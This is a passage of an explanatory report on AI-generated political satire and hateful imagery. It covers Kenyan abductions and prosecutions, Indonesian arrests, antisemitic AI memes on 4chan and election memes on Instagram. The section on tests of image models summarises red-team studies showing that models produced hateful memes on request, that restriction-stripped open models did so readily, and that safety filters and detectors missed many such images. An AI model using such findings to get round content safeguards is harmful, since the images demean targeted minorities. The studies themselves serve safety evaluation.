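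The abductors seem to have been punishing criticism of the government, whether or not it involved AI. Two of the commission's 82 cases have a well-supported link to an AI image, and even in those the motive is inferred. Mwangi believes he was abducted because of the coffin picture, but he also ran a popular account that commented on politics. A cartoonist who drew his own pictures was abducted too, as was Kavuli, whose captors asked him why he was "troubling the government", according to court papers cited in OCCRP's *Kenyan police under fire in court cases about abductions*. AI let people who could not draw criticise the government in pictures, which exposed them to the same danger as the cartoonist.

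The captives were gone for about two weeks. Mugo (2025), in *Billy Mwangi whipped and beaten during abduction Ordeal*, reports that Mwangi's captors kept him alone in a dark room on one meal a day. Kavuli said in an affidavit that his captors stripped and handcuffed the prisoners and beat them daily, sometimes with electric cables. On 30 December Mwangi's parents apologised to Ruto in a video for their son's online activity and promised to discipline him (Kenyans.co.ke, *Billy Mwangi's Parents Apologise to Ruto in Video Calling for His Release*). Mwangi was released without charge a week later.

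### Denials, and Ruto's statement

The head of the police said on 26 December that his officers were not responsible. The commission replied that the abductions were happening in broad daylight, some recorded by security cameras, and that nobody had been arrested. Politicians allied to Ruto's party claimed that young Kenyans were abducting themselves. Mwangi told Madung that he was speaking about his ordeal partly to answer that claim.

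Rights groups blamed a secretive unit drawn from the intelligence and counter-terrorism agencies. Rigathi Gachagua, Ruto's former deputy, made a similar accusation at a press conference, DW reported. He had fallen out with Ruto and lost his office, so he had a motive to make it.

No court has established who abducted the image makers, but there is considerable circumstantial evidence that the state did. Kavuli's captors told him that he was under arrest and questioned him about his criticism of the government. Five captives then reappeared on the same day in five different towns and cities. Independent kidnappers would have had little reason to coordinate this, which suggests that a single organisation held the captives or ordered their release.

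In May 2025 Ruto told a press conference that all those who had disappeared "have been brought back to their families", and that he had given "clarity and firm instructions" that nothing similar would happen again. AFP wrote that he appeared to take responsibility. He did not say who had carried out the abductions, and an instruction to prevent them is not a confession. But it would achieve little unless the abductors, or officials able to stop them, answered to him. His claim that everyone had returned is also hard to check against the commission's count of 29 people missing five months earlier.

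The abductions seem to have become rarer. Agutu (2025), in *57 Killings, 661 complaints*, reports that the commission recorded 15 cases between December 2024 and December 2025, compared with 82 in the second half of 2024. The two periods overlap in December 2024, and the figures are comparable only if the commission counted the same way in both. The commission also documented 57 deaths linked to violations of the right to life over the later period, so fewer abductions did not mean that critics were safe.

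### A funeral caption in court

David Mokaya's case did reach a judge. Mokaya, a 24-year-old finance student at Moi University in western Kenya, was accused of posting a picture on X on 13 November 2024, a month before the abductions. It showed soldiers in ceremonial uniform escorting a casket draped in the Kenyan flag. According to the charge, the caption read "President William Ruto's body leaves Lee Funeral Home", naming a real funeral home in Nairobi.

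The picture may not have been AI-generated. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *Kenya court due to rule on cybercrimes law* (2026) says it was, but reports from the courtroom do not, and AFP describes the offence as a fake caption. A chief inspector conceded under cross-examination that the picture did not show Ruto (Walter, 2025, *Chief Inspector testifies in case against student accused of publishing post*), so only the caption connected it to him.

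Prosecutors charged Mokaya under section 22 of the Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act, which made it a crime to intentionally publish false information. The maximum penalty was two years in prison and a fine of five million shillings, according to *Kenya*, by the free-expression group ARTICLE 19. His lawyer argued that the post was political satire. The prosecution had a stronger argument than it would have had over a cartoonish coffin, because the plausible ceremony, real location and news-style wording could all make someone believe the president had died. The chief inspector said the caption had caused public concern.

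On 19 February 2026 a Nairobi magistrate acquitted Mokaya without settling that question. Nation's *Ruto false information case collapses, David Mokaya acquitted* reports that the prosecution had no login records or device data to show that he had written the post. Three other people shared the account, and nobody called them as witnesses. Police had obtained his personal data from the phone company Safaricom without a court order. *University student demands Ksh.200M after court acquits him* (Walter, 2026) adds that the magistrate found the seizure of Mokaya's devices unlawful. His lawyer demanded 200 million shillings in compensation.

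The acquittal protects suspects from careless policing, but it would not help a satirist who signs their work. Another accused critic, Nuru Okanga, was acquitted on slightly broader grounds. The magistrate found no proof that Okanga had made or shared the video in question, or that it could incite violence or disorder, according to Radio Generation's *Nairobi court acquits Nuru Okanga in cybercrime case*.

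Meanwhile, in January 2026, prosecutors had charged Harrison Mumia, who leads the society Atheists in Kenya, under the same section in a case that clearly involved AI images. Nairobi Leo reports that the charge concerned images showing Ruto as dead, posted on 30 December 2025 through a pseudonymous Facebook account and Mumia's own Instagram account. Citizen Digital's *Atheists’ leader Mumia charged over publishing false images of President Ruto* says prosecutors accused him of suggesting that Ruto was critically ill or dead.

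Two months later, on 6 March 2026, the Court of Appeal declared the act's two offences of false publication, sections 22 and 23, unconstitutional. NTV Kenya's *Court quashes sections of cybercrimes law used against bloggers, activists* reports that the judges accepted that the provisions might catch some "obnoxious characters" but thought the risk to innocent citizens too great. The Standard's *Court invalidates law giving police a blank cheque to hunt online liars* predicted that Mumia would benefit.

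The ruling may not last, because the director of public prosecutions has appealed, arguing that it leaves a legal vacuum around false publications. On 17 July 2026, in *The Speaker, National Assembly v The Bloggers Association of Kenya*, the Supreme Court of Kenya gave the speaker of parliament seven more days to file notice of an appeal. The court has not yet ruled on whether the two offences are constitutional.

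### Testing the coffin picture for incitement

Officials complained that the coffin pictures were threatening, which was not the complaint in Mokaya's charge. In January 2025 the interior minister, Kipchumba Murkomen, condemned AI images of political leaders and promised that people who used social media "to threaten others" would face the full force of the law. If the pictures urged someone to kill Ruto, satire would be a poor defence.

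The best-known international test for incitement comes from the Rabat Plan of Action, which experts convened by the UN human rights office adopted in Morocco in 2012. The plan interprets a treaty rule against advocating national, racial or religious hatred in a way that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. The coffin picture arguably falls outside that rule because Ruto's opponents were attacking a politician, not a national, racial or religious group. The plan's six factors can still help assess whether the picture could have led to violence. The UN human rights office expects a statement to satisfy all six before a state treats it as a crime.

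1. Context means the social and political conditions when the statement appeared. Kenya was tense. A crowd had stormed parliament six months earlier, and more than 1,000 people had died in violence after the 2007 election. On the other hand, the street protests had faded by December, and Kenyans were used to seeing Ruto in rude memes. This factor gives a prosecutor something to work with.
2. The speaker's status matters because followers may act on the word of a minister, a preacher or a militia leader. Mwangi was a student with a popular X account. He held no office and led no organisation.
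3. Intent must go beyond carelessness or recklessness. The speaker has to mean to stir an audience to act against a target. Mwangi says that he liked to voice concern when Kenyans were unhappy. That is his own account, but the authorities never charged him or published evidence of any other purpose.
4. Content and form covers how provocative and direct the statement was, and its style. A dead president in a coffin is certainly provocative. But the picture shows no killer, weapon or method, and asks nobody to do anything. A caption could change this, and the reports on Mwangi do not mention one that called for violence.
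5. Extent covers the size of the audience, how public the statement was, and whether the audience could act on it. Mwangi's picture was public and went viral, so it meets most of this factor. Few of the people who saw it could have got anywhere near a guarded head of state.
6. Likelihood requires a reasonable probability that the statement would lead to the harm, and soon. The violence need not actually happen. Nobody has reported an attack or a plan to attack Ruto that grew out of the pictures.

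The picture mostly meets the Rabat test's extent factor and arguably meets the context factor. It does not meet those on speaker, intent, directness and likelihood, so it was not incitement under that test. The result would be the same under American law. Since *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government can punish a call for lawbreaking only if the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed.

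The picture fails the incitement test but could still be a threat, because a threat works by frightening its target, whether or not it is likely to move an audience to act. The case for calling it a threat starts with its subject, the death of a named living man. People do use coffins to threaten, for example by leaving one outside a target's house. The fear also has some basis in Kenya, where assassins killed the minister Tom Mboya in 1969 and the member of parliament J. M. Kariuki in 1975. When hundreds of strangers post pictures of a president's corpse, his bodyguards cannot tell which of them intends to harm him, and AI lets a person with a serious grudge make a realistic picture in seconds.

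These are good reasons for the bodyguards to look at the accounts, but weaker reasons to punish the people behind them. A coffin outside someone's house is frightening because it proves that the sender knows the address and has been there. A picture on a public timeline proves neither, and it doesn't show what its maker intends to do. It can express an ugly wish that Ruto were dead, or an ordinary political judgement that his presidency is finished.

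The state's own conduct also undermines the claim that these images were threats. Prosecutors charged Mokaya and Mumia with publishing falsehoods over posts that showed Ruto as dead, which is an odd choice if officials thought the posts were death threats. If Mwangi had made a real threat, the police could have arrested him and brought him before a judge to hear the evidence. Even a real threat would not have justified sending masked men in a pick-up truck to take him.

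### The kissing presidents

The Indonesian police acted openly and cited specific laws. In early May 2025 they arrested an art and design student at the Bandung Institute of Technology, whom they identified only by her initials, SSS. She had posted an AI-generated image on X that showed President Prabowo Subianto kissing his predecessor, Joko Widodo, on the mouth.

Artists have used a kiss between leaders to mock politics before. In 1990 Dmitri Vrubel painted the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev kissing Erich Honecker of East Germany on a stretch of the Berlin Wall. *Satire is protected speech* (2025), a Jakarta Post editorial, similarly read the student's picture as a comment on political collusion between Prabowo and Widodo. SSS apparently also meant to protest the lack of rules on AI, which threatens artists' livelihoods. *The Creator of the Jokowi-Prabowo Meme Must Not Be Criminalized!*,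 a statement by the Southeast Asian digital rights group SAFEnet, says that she had explained the meme this way.

SAFEnet identifies two main charges under Indonesia's Electronic Information and Transactions Law, which together carried up to 12 years in prison. Article 27(1) concerns decency, and Article 35 forbids creating or altering electronic information so that it appears authentic. The Jakarta Post's editorial says that police charged SSS with defamation, but its news report, *Police release ITB student arrested over ‘indecent’ meme* (Uli and Indra, 2025), also describes charges of manipulating electronic information. SAFEnet's version is more specific and probably right.

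The decency charge looks weak because a revision of the law limits it to nudity, genitals and sexual activity that offends local norms, and exempts art and acts in the public interest. The picture contained no nudity, and SAFEnet argues that a kiss on the lips is a sign of affection and not automatically sexual. A prosecutor could dispute that, since the test depends on the norms of the time and place, but would still have to overcome the exemptions.

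The manipulation charge is a harder problem for AI satire in general, because SSS's joke may also have been a deepfake. But Article 35 depends on whether the maker intended something to seem authentic. SAFEnet says SSS openly stated that she had used AI, and the Jakarta Post's editors thought nobody who knew Indonesian politics would take the kiss literally. If the police could ignore both points, Article 35 would cover almost any realistic caricature.

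The president's office responded more leniently than the police. Its communications chief, Hasan Nasbi, told the state news agency ANTARA (2025) that SSS was young and perhaps too enthusiastic, and that she deserved counselling. He said Prabowo had not reported her, but he regretted expression that leads to insults or hatred, and left any breach of the law to the police. Widodo called the meme "overboard", but it is unclear whether he made a complaint.

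On Sunday 11 May the police suspended SSS's detention after appeals from her and her parents. The police announced that she and her family had apologised to both men. Her lawyer said she had also agreed to corrective counselling by her parents and her institute. The institute publicly thanked the president and the national police chief. SAFEnet objected that suspending the detention left the case open, and called for her unconditional release and an end to the proceedings.

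The charges still stood when the Jakarta Post published its editorial on 16 May, and it is unclear whether the police have formally closed the case since. SSS could return to her studies after her detention was suspended, but while the charges stand, she has a strong reason not to make another such picture.

SAFEnet also contrasted the speed of the arrest with how police treat ordinary victims of deepfakes. The group recorded 36 violations involving AI-altered images in 2024. In one, police in South Jakarta turned away a mother who reported a manipulated picture of her child in underwear, and another force accepted her report only after the case went viral. SAFEnet says police have not resolved the deepfake cases it cites. One mishandled report doesn't show how every force behaves, but the comparison weakens any claim that the police were simply enforcing a law against fakes.

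### Arrests over Prabowo's remarks on Iran

Article 35 featured in another case in August 2026. On 31 July, Prabowo said that Iran possesses nuclear weapons, and many Indonesians criticised him for it. A person known as FSS complained to the West Java police on 4 August about a post on Threads, Meta's text-based social network. Within days the police had arrested two people in the city of Cimahi. They suspected AYP of creating, editing and posting the content, and AF of leaving provocative comments under it. Amnesty International Indonesia's *Release citizens arrested for social media posts on Prabowo's Iran statement* (2026) describes the case but does not state that the post was AI-generated.

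The police said they would also act against comments they considered incitement. FSS had told them that the post threatened the integrity of the nation and could cause unrest. Amnesty International Indonesia replied that the post was not directed at FSS. It also cited a 2025 Constitutional Court ruling, issued just days before the police arrested SSS. The court had ruled that disturbances in digital space are not crimes under the electronic information law, and that the president and state institutions cannot bring defamation complaints.

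Amnesty says AYP and AF face up to four years in prison and a fine of 200 million rupiah. The prison term is a third of the one SSS faced, although both cases include charges under Article 35. Incitement is also too strong a word for the post. On the facts Amnesty gives, the two were arguing about a claim the president had made, and no one has identified an act of violence that they urged. On 7 August, Amnesty demanded their immediate release. The outcome of the case is not yet clear.

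### Did the punishments silence people?

Any chilling effect is difficult to measure because people who decide not to post leave no record. Mwaura writes that Kenyan activists kept adapting, turning to encrypted messages and other ways of avoiding surveillance. But he read public posts, so he could hardly have detected people who had stopped posting. The Jakarta Post worried that many Indonesians would now be too intimidated to post satire, but it had no figures either.

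Punishment does not seem to have suppressed the pictures. The Jakarta Post noted that the arrest of SSS drew more attention to the kissing meme, which stayed online. Mwangi told Madung that Kenyans had marched for his release and "made a lot of noise online". If the charge against Mumia is accurate, someone was still posting AI images of a dead Ruto a year after the abductions.

The people involved suffered even without a conviction. Mokaya waited 15 months for his acquittal, and his lawyer told the court that trauma had left him unable to speak. *Student charged over Ruto post seeks court intervention over alleged privacy breach* (Walter, 2026) reports that Mokaya went back to court within days to stop the alleged disclosure of his personal data. Mwangi said he could no longer go into town because he and his parents feared for his safety. Kavuli's captors warned him not to speak.

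Other young Kenyans could see the risk. Amnesty International's *Authorities weaponized social media and digital tools to suppress Gen Z protests* (2025) describes a coordinated campaign of online intimidation against activists between June 2024 and July 2025. In June 2025, the teacher and blogger Albert Ojwang died in police custody in Nairobi. NTV Kenya links his death to the enforcement of the cybercrimes law. Arrests over posts have continued since judges struck down part of that law. In July 2026, another university student, Hesbon Mauti Thomas, pleaded not guilty to a charge over an allegedly offensive TikTok post about Ruto, according to Capital FM's *University Student Charged Over Alleged Offensive TikTok Post Targeting Ruto* (2026).

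The clearest example of a chilling effect is Kibet, the cartoonist who probably never used AI. On the day of his release, he told an interviewer that he would stop drawing silhouettes but continue his activism. Nation's *Cartoonist Kibet Bull makes witty comeback with coded messages to government* later reported that he was reposting other people's criticism and adding coded jokes about politicians, usually with a photograph or newspaper clipping instead of a cartoon.

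## Hateful images presented as jokes on 4chan

The Kenyan and Indonesian images mocked presidents, who could call on police forces. On 4chan, an anonymous image forum, people use the same kind of software to mock Jews, Black people and other minorities, and they too say they are joking. Christopher Poole founded the site in 2003 for discussions of Japanese comics and animation. Users post without registering, and moderators remove very little. The politics board, /pol/ ("Politically Incorrect"), was a source of racist memes long before text-to-image models existed. Researchers who studied posts from 2016 and 2017 found that Jews were the most common target of the board's hateful memes.

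### Sixty-six AI images

In *The Ethics of Generative AI in Anonymous Spaces*, Gaba and De Cristofaro (2025) studied the AI images that the board's users share. They focused on threads tagged "memetic warfare general", where users swap AI pictures, compare models and discuss propaganda, and collected about 900 images from April to July 2024.

According to the paper's abstract, all 900 pictures came from the board. According to its method section, more than 800 came from an account on X that posts 4chan material, and only about 100 came from the board's own threads. The account's name includes the words "AI Terror", so whoever ran it probably chose pictures for their shock value.

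Gaba and De Cristofaro ran all 900 images through an AI-image detector and kept those that scored above 0.85 out of 1. That left 100 images, 66 of them unique by their count. They give no error rate for the detector, so some of the 66 may have been made by people, and the detector may have missed other AI images.

They then wrote a short description of each picture's content and tone, and grouped the pictures into themes. A picture could belong to several themes, so the shares add up to more than 100 per cent.

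| Theme | Share of the 66 images | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Strong far-right political views | about 70% | 46 |
| Recognisable figures | 69.7% | 46 |
| Racist elements | 28.8% | 19 |
| Antisemitic content | 28.8% | 19 |
| Pepe the Frog, a cartoon character popular in memes | 19.7% | 13 |
| Politicians shown in exaggerated or demeaning ways | about 10% | 7 |
| Nazi-related imagery | 9.1% | 6 |
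| Playful or non-political memes | about 5% | 3 |

Gaba and De Cristofaro's coding of the images is loose. They do not report whether two people sorted the images independently, or how often the two agreed. They describe the far-right images as often parodying social figures or criticising progressive movements, which ordinary conservatives also do. Their example of a politician shown in an exaggerated or demeaning way is Donald Trump holding an assault rifle, which many of his supporters would find flattering.

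The sample is good evidence that some people in these circles used image models to make antisemitic and racist pictures in 2024, and it shows which formats they liked, but it doesn't reliably show how common such pictures were. Even if the 66 images had been chosen at random, a result of 28.8 per cent would be compatible with a true share of about 19 to 41 per cent. The sample was far from random, and because the posters are anonymous, a few people could have made most of the pictures in it.

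For *AnimalFarm*, Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026) collected 792 images from the same board in the first half of March 2026, without filtering by keyword. Two reviewers kept only pictures that both considered hateful and that showed a clear scene without relying mainly on text. Of the 792, 35 passed, or about 4 per cent. This result doesn't refute the earlier figures, because the screening was much stricter and the collection was not limited to AI images. Anyone quoting a percentage for "hate on 4chan" should therefore explain how the researchers chose and counted the pictures.

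A small forum can still matter if its images spread elsewhere. Gaba and De Cristofaro cite earlier research that found content from the board often spread to Twitter and Reddit. They also found similar images on the board and on the X account, but this adds little evidence of spread because the account was already known for carrying the board's material.

### Film posters and cartoons

One picture in the sample imitates a Disney-Pixar film poster. It has an invented title and shows an elderly man in Jewish religious dress standing in a desert with two babies in his arms. Gaba and De Cristofaro think the maker probably meant to mock Jewish families with an antisemitic stereotype. The picture is a parody in form, but it doesn't criticise Pixar. People associate Pixar's style with childhood and warmth, so the hostility has to come from the title and the stereotype. Someone who misses the reference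 might see only an odd family film.

Another picture shows Adolf Hitler in sunglasses and braces, in the style of a 1980s poster. The caption taunts anyone who is offended.

Chu and colleagues compare Nazi drawings of Jews as rats and octopuses with recent AI images on TikTok that use apes to demean Black people. One used a gorilla in a pink wig to mock Black women and had 3.9 million views before it was removed.

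The fake Pixar film has also become a common format on mainstream platforms. CyberWell's *AI-Generated Antisemitism* (2026) examines 307 posts from January 2025 to February 2026, including fake trailers for a cartoon comedy set in a concentration camp. The posts drew more than 30 million views in total, and they show that a few people can reach a very large audience. One Instagram user made about 5.5 per cent of the posts but drew 18.6 per cent of the views, mostly with fake news reports, and sold antisemitic merchandise through his profile. CyberWell is an advocacy group that searched for antisemitic posts, so its collection cannot show what share of AI content is antisemitic.

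### A joke about a threat to a sheriff

In early 2023 Mike Chitwood, the sheriff of Volusia County in Florida, angered 4chan users by condemning antisemitic propaganda there. Richard Golden, a 38-year-old from New Jersey, posted on the site's politics board about putting a bullet in Chitwood's head. According to Kotaku's *Man Arrested After Making 'Minecraft' Death Threat To Sheriff*, he ended the post by setting the shooting in the video game Minecraft.

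Police arrested him at his mother's home that March. His reference to a game did not keep him out of prison, and in December a judge sentenced him to 366 days, out of a possible 15 years, according to WKMG's *New Jersey man who threatened Volusia Sheriff Chitwood gets year in prison* (2023). Reports differ on what he wrote. WKMG reports that he told other people to shoot Chitwood, which would be closer to incitement, while NBC Miami's *Man Accused of Threatening Florida Sheriff Who Condemned Antisemitic Propaganda* describes a threat to do it himself.

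One of the 66 AI images, about this case, shows Chitwood as a frightened, elderly police officer with Steve, the hero of Minecraft, behind him. Gaba and De Cristofaro interpret it as a claim that Golden should not have been arrested, because he had mentioned the game.

This picture is arguably political satire, since it ridicules a public official and comments on a real prosecution. A newspaper cartoonist could defend a cartoon on the same grounds. The picture doesn't call for anyone to hurt Chitwood, so it wouldn't count as incitement under the Rabat test. But it mocks a man whom a stranger had threatened to kill, and it invites viewers to enjoy his fear. Golden was the first of several men arrested for threatening Chitwood, who might well take the picture as a sign that the threats would continue.

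On balance, the picture is cruel mockery and a bad defence of a threat, but it is not itself a threat unless someone sent it to Chitwood's home or posted it with his address.

### What tests of image models have found since 2023

*Unsafe Diffusion* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) was among the first studies to measure how readily image models produce hateful memes and other unsafe pictures. The researchers tested Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 2 and two other models with three sets of harmful prompts and one set of ordinary captions. Software they trained to judge the roughly 17,000 resulting images classed 14.56 per cent as unsafe. *On the Generation of Unsafe Images and Hateful Memes From Text-To-Image Models* (Qu, 2023) reports the lowest rate for DALL-E 2, at 7.16 per cent, and the highest for Stable Diffusion, at 18.92 per cent. Even the ordinary captions led to an unsafe image about once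 in 200 attempts.

The researchers counted sexual, violent, disturbing and political images as "unsafe", as well as hateful ones, so their total could include ordinary satire about politicians.

Their second experiment was about hateful memes. They used Stable Diffusion and three image-editing methods to try to turn two existing images, an antisemitic caricature of a Jewish merchant and Pepe the Frog, into memes aimed at particular people or groups. An attempt counted as a success if the result kept the features of the original meme and showed the target. The best method succeeded 24 per cent of the time (30 per cent for the merchant and 18 per cent for the frog), and the average across all three methods was 14 per cent.

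The 24 per cent figure is based on only 100 pictures, which the researchers checked by hand. They also counted Pepe as a hateful meme, although the Anti-Defamation League, an American group that tracks antisemitism, has acknowledged that most versions of the frog are not bigoted. Still, a failure rate of about three in four is no great obstacle when each attempt takes seconds. The researchers found the successful pictures comparable to versions that people had made by hand, and their own safety software recognised only 44 per cent of them as unsafe.

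*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) later confirmed that software struggles with hate in particular. It tested eight classifiers on about 10,000 real and AI-generated images, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a classifier misses harmful images or flags harmless ones. The classifiers averaged close to 0.8 on sexual and shocking images but below 0.6 on hateful ones. Some classifiers trained only on real photographs did worse on AI-generated images. The researchers also found the task hard, reaching only moderate agreement when they labelled the images themselves.

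The problem persists in newer image models. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) covers five open models, some of which hobbyists had altered to remove restrictions. Human judges examined 1,500 images and found harmful stereotypes in 43.6 per cent of those generated from prompts designed to produce such stereotypes.

Chu and colleagues asked open-weight models and hosted services for hateful scenes with cartoon animals and a toy character. Of 14,250 planned requests, 88.3 per cent produced a hateful image. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 had the lowest rate, but it still produced hateful images for two-thirds of the written prompts, so filters on hosted services stopped only a minority of requests. The best existing detector found 73.9 per cent of the hateful images. A detector the researchers trained on similar pictures reached an F1 score of 0.979. This suggests that companies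 could detect such images much better, although the test pictures apparently came from the same collection as the training pictures.

The two tests used different tasks and different measures of success, so the rise from 24 to 88 per cent is not a trend. Both also measure how a model responds to requests for hateful content, not how often people make them.

### Right-wing Telegram groups in three countries

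One study examined what supporters of right-wing populists in Latin America shared on the messaging app Telegram. The researcher followed six open groups, two each for Jair Bolsonaro in Brazil, Javier Milei in Argentina and Nayib Bukele in El Salvador. In each pair, one group was considered a politician's official account, and supporters ran the other. The researcher collected about 25,500 images from the weeks around presidential elections between September 2022 and February 2024, and also attended rallies and interviewed supporters.

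AI-generated images made up less than 2 per cent of the total across all six groups combined. The share was 0.51 per cent in the largest Brazilian group, between 3.5 and 5 per cent in the Argentine groups, and 6.16 per cent in El Salvador. These figures may be too high, because the researcher counted an image as AI-made if a detector put the probability at 50 per cent or more. When real AI images are this rare, mislabelling a few ordinary pictures in every hundred could account for most of the total.

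The AI images mostly glorified leaders. They showed Milei as a Roman warrior with an army of lions, Jesus kissing Bolsonaro, and superheroes bowing to Bukele. People usually made the insulting pictures by hand. One showed the head of Bolsonaro's rival, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, in a toilet, and another, from Argentina, showed an immigrant couple with a monkey for a child. Some insulting images were made with AI, including one of the Brazilian environmentalist Marina Silva as a grotesque creature.

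The researcher uses the term "memetic violence" for jokes that make aggression against opponents or minorities seem trivial or legitimate. The groups contained plenty of aggression. Under pictures of political enemies in Brazil, members wrote that someone should have been killed or should be shot in the head. Supporters used similar language at rallies, and in January 2023 a crowd of Bolsonaro's supporters stormed Brazil's congress, supreme court and presidential offices.

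The study concludes that generative AI plays a central role in this communication, reinforces polarisation and makes violence seem more legitimate. It offers strong evidence of hostility in the groups but weak evidence that AI caused it. People who join a Bolsonaro group usually support Bolsonaro already, and the researcher did not compare their views before and after seeing the memes. The AI images also tended to attract praise for the leader, while most of the violent comments responded to pictures of enemies, which were usually handmade. On these figures, AI added little to a meme culture that was already violent.

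### Do such images count as satire?

People who post hateful memes often say that they were just joking and should not be blamed for the content. This defence is sometimes sincere. Jokes lose their context online, and readers often cannot distinguish an extremist's post from a parody of one. But extremists have also used the defence as a tactic. In 2017 someone leaked the style guide of the *Daily Stormer*, a neo-Nazi website, to HuffPost. Andrew Anglin, who wrote the guide, told contributors to keep the tone light so that outsiders could not tell whether they were joking, and admitted that this was "obviously a ploy".

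Even if the maker of the poster of Hitler in sunglasses only wanted to break a taboo, the picture still makes a mass murderer look stylish, and the caption makes any objection part of the fun. The defence that the maker was joking would be relevant to a charge of incitement, which depends partly on intent, but it doesn't make the picture less insulting to the people Hitler tried to exterminate.

Joking may also help hateful posts stay online. CyberWell found that platforms had removed 63.5 per cent of the posts in its collection, but 87.3 per cent of those that explicitly glorified, justified or called for violence. The posts that remained typically relied on mockery, stereotypes or labels such as "#satire", but they were also less explicit, so the figures do not show whether joking helped keep them online. Removal rates also differed widely by platform, at 88.2 per cent on TikTok and 20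 per cent on X.

Other people say such images are not satire, because satire must criticise the powerful. In *The degenerative aesthetics of the dankest meme lords* (European Journal of Humour Research, 2025), Bricker traces this view to scholars who admired American programmes such as *The Daily Show*. Alison Dagnes, for example, argued in 2012 that satire aims to knock institutions down and so suits liberals better than conservatives. The rule is attractive because it would protect a Kenyan student who depicted his president in a coffin but not someone who mocks Jewish families.

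The rule that satire should target the powerful works badly for one of the images CyberWell collected. A Facebook user responded to praise for Trump's military action in Venezuela with an AI-generated picture of Trump in a skullcap and sidelocks, and a caption about taking Venezuela's oil. Trump is powerful, and accusing a president of seizing another country's oil is ordinary political criticism. But the joke depends on the viewer associating Jews with greed and theft, so an image can criticise power and spread hatred at the same time. The rule also leaves open who counts as powerful. Antisemites often believe that Jews secretly control governments and banks, so they could claim to be criticising power whenever they mock Jews.

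Bricker rejects the rule and accepts that far-right memes are satirical. Writers have used satire for centuries both to enforce social norms and to break them, and Bricker uses the word as a description, not as praise. Bricker prefers to ask what a piece of satire does. Far-right memes draw sympathisers together by amusing them, and they exclude or provoke everyone else. Over time they can make extreme opinions seem like normal subjects for discussion.

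That approach explains the fake Pixar poster better than an argument over its genre would. People who recognise the stereotype enjoy sharing a joke, Jewish viewers learn that they are its target, and the children's-film style makes anyone who complains look humourless. The weakness is that Bricker infers such effects from the memes and other scholars' work, without studying viewers. Nobody has measured whether the poster changed anyone's opinion of Jews. To apply the approach, a moderator would need to know who saw a picture and how they reacted, which is much harder to find out than what the picture shows.

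Bricker argues that grainy images, clashing fonts and clumsy cutting and pasting help far-right memes seem too careless to take seriously, even when someone has spent hours on them. AI also complicates this account, because a user can make a polished picture in seconds with an image model. The Pixar poster can pass as a joke without looking shoddy because viewers associate its style with the innocence of children's films.

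## AI memes in the 2024 US and 2025 Canadian elections

The 4chan samples were too small and too hand-picked to show how common AI images are. Researchers have a better chance of measuring this during elections, because huge numbers of people post about the same few politicians in the same weeks. Three teams have counted AI images in ordinary users' election posts, two before the US presidential vote of November 2024 and one around the Canadian vote of April 2025. Their software classed between 5 and 12 per cent of the images as AI-made. A fourth team studied what the candidates' campaigns published.

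### Counting memes on Instagram

*The Meme Is the Message* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analysed 239,526 Instagram images about the US election, found by searching for keywords such as "trump2024" and "coconuttree", a reference to a much-mocked line from a speech by Kamala Harris. The data start on 5 April 2024 and end on 9 August, because Meta closed the search tool, CrowdTangle, that month. The period includes the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and Harris's replacement of Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate, but not the last three months of the campaign.

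Chang and colleagues tested separately whether each image was a meme and whether AI had made it, since a meme can reuse an old film still and an AI picture can be a plain illustration. They used Provenance, a detector developed by OpenAI, to judge whether an image was AI-made. To identify memes, they gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that can read pictures, a definition of a meme and had it estimate the probability that each image was one. They counted an image as an AI meme if it passed both tests.

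About 10 per cent of the posts were memes. AI was used to make 5.2 per cent of all the images and 15.3 per cent of the memes. That works out to about 3,700 AI memes, and an AI share nearly four times as high among memes as among other images. One AI meme put Trump on a poster in the style of *Back to the Future*. Another put Biden's head on a cyborg that was "being prepared for the presidential debate". The traditional memes included a portrait of Elizabeth I, England's "Virgin Queen", with a caption about Harris never having given birth.

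Two research assistants checked 500 random images by hand, and the software agreed with them 85 to 92 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence that the software can detect AI images, because they are so rare that a program that classed every picture as human-made would be right about 95 per cent of the time. A random 500 would also contain only about 26 AI images, too few to measure how often Provenance missed one.

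### Why memes did better than AI images

Chang and colleagues used linear regression to find out what drew likes and comments. This method estimates how an outcome changes with one feature of a post while the others stay the same. Their first model included the account's follower count, the subject of the picture, whether it was a meme and whether AI had made it. Follower count mattered most. Pictures about war, religion, technology and protest drew more likes, while those about healthcare, energy, immigration and the economy drew fewer. Memes drew 0.25 to 0.35 standard deviations more engagement than other posts. AI images drew less engagement than other images.

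A second model tested whether AI and the meme format worked differently in combination:

log(likes) = *a* + *b* × followers + *c* × meme + *d* × AI + *e* × (meme × AI)

"Meme" and "AI" are each 1 if the description fits and 0 if it does not, so the last term applies only to AI memes. This term, called the interaction effect, measures how far AI memes depart from what we would expect from the two separate effects. Chang and colleagues found that *c* was positive, *d* was negative and *e* was positive.

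As an invented example, suppose an ordinary photograph from one account gets 100 likes, a traditional meme gets 140, and an AI picture that is not a meme gets 80. The model uses logarithms, so the separate effects multiply. With no interaction, an AI meme would get 100 × 1.4 × 0.8 = 112 likes. If it gets 134 instead, the interaction is positive and multiplies likes by about 1.2, but the AI meme still gets slightly fewer likes than the traditional one.

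A positive interaction therefore doesn't prove that AI makes a meme more popular, because it would have to outweigh the general penalty for AI images. In this example, that would take a factor of more than 1.25. Chang and colleagues call the gain for AI memes "synergistic" in the abstract but slight in the discussion. They also say in one place that the gain was stronger for likes and in another that it was stronger for comments.

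The researchers suggest two reasons why format mattered more than AI. A meme combines a picture with words, so it can make a political point that a picture alone may not. A purely synthetic picture may also strike people as inauthentic, whereas a meme requires someone to choose a joke and a format that the audience will recognise. Both explanations are plausible, but the regression doesn't test them.

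The kind of account may also explain part of the result. Memes made up 27.6 per cent of the content among the 139 most prominent accounts, compared with about 10 per cent across the whole collection. People follow meme pages because they like memes, so a meme will do well there for reasons that follower counts do not capture. Comparing memes with other pictures from the same account would be a fairer test.

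AI memes and traditional memes mostly rose and fell together, with peaks around the June debate between Biden and Trump, the shooting in July and Biden's withdrawal. This suggests people used AI memes to react to the news, as they already did with traditional memes.

### "Generative memesis"

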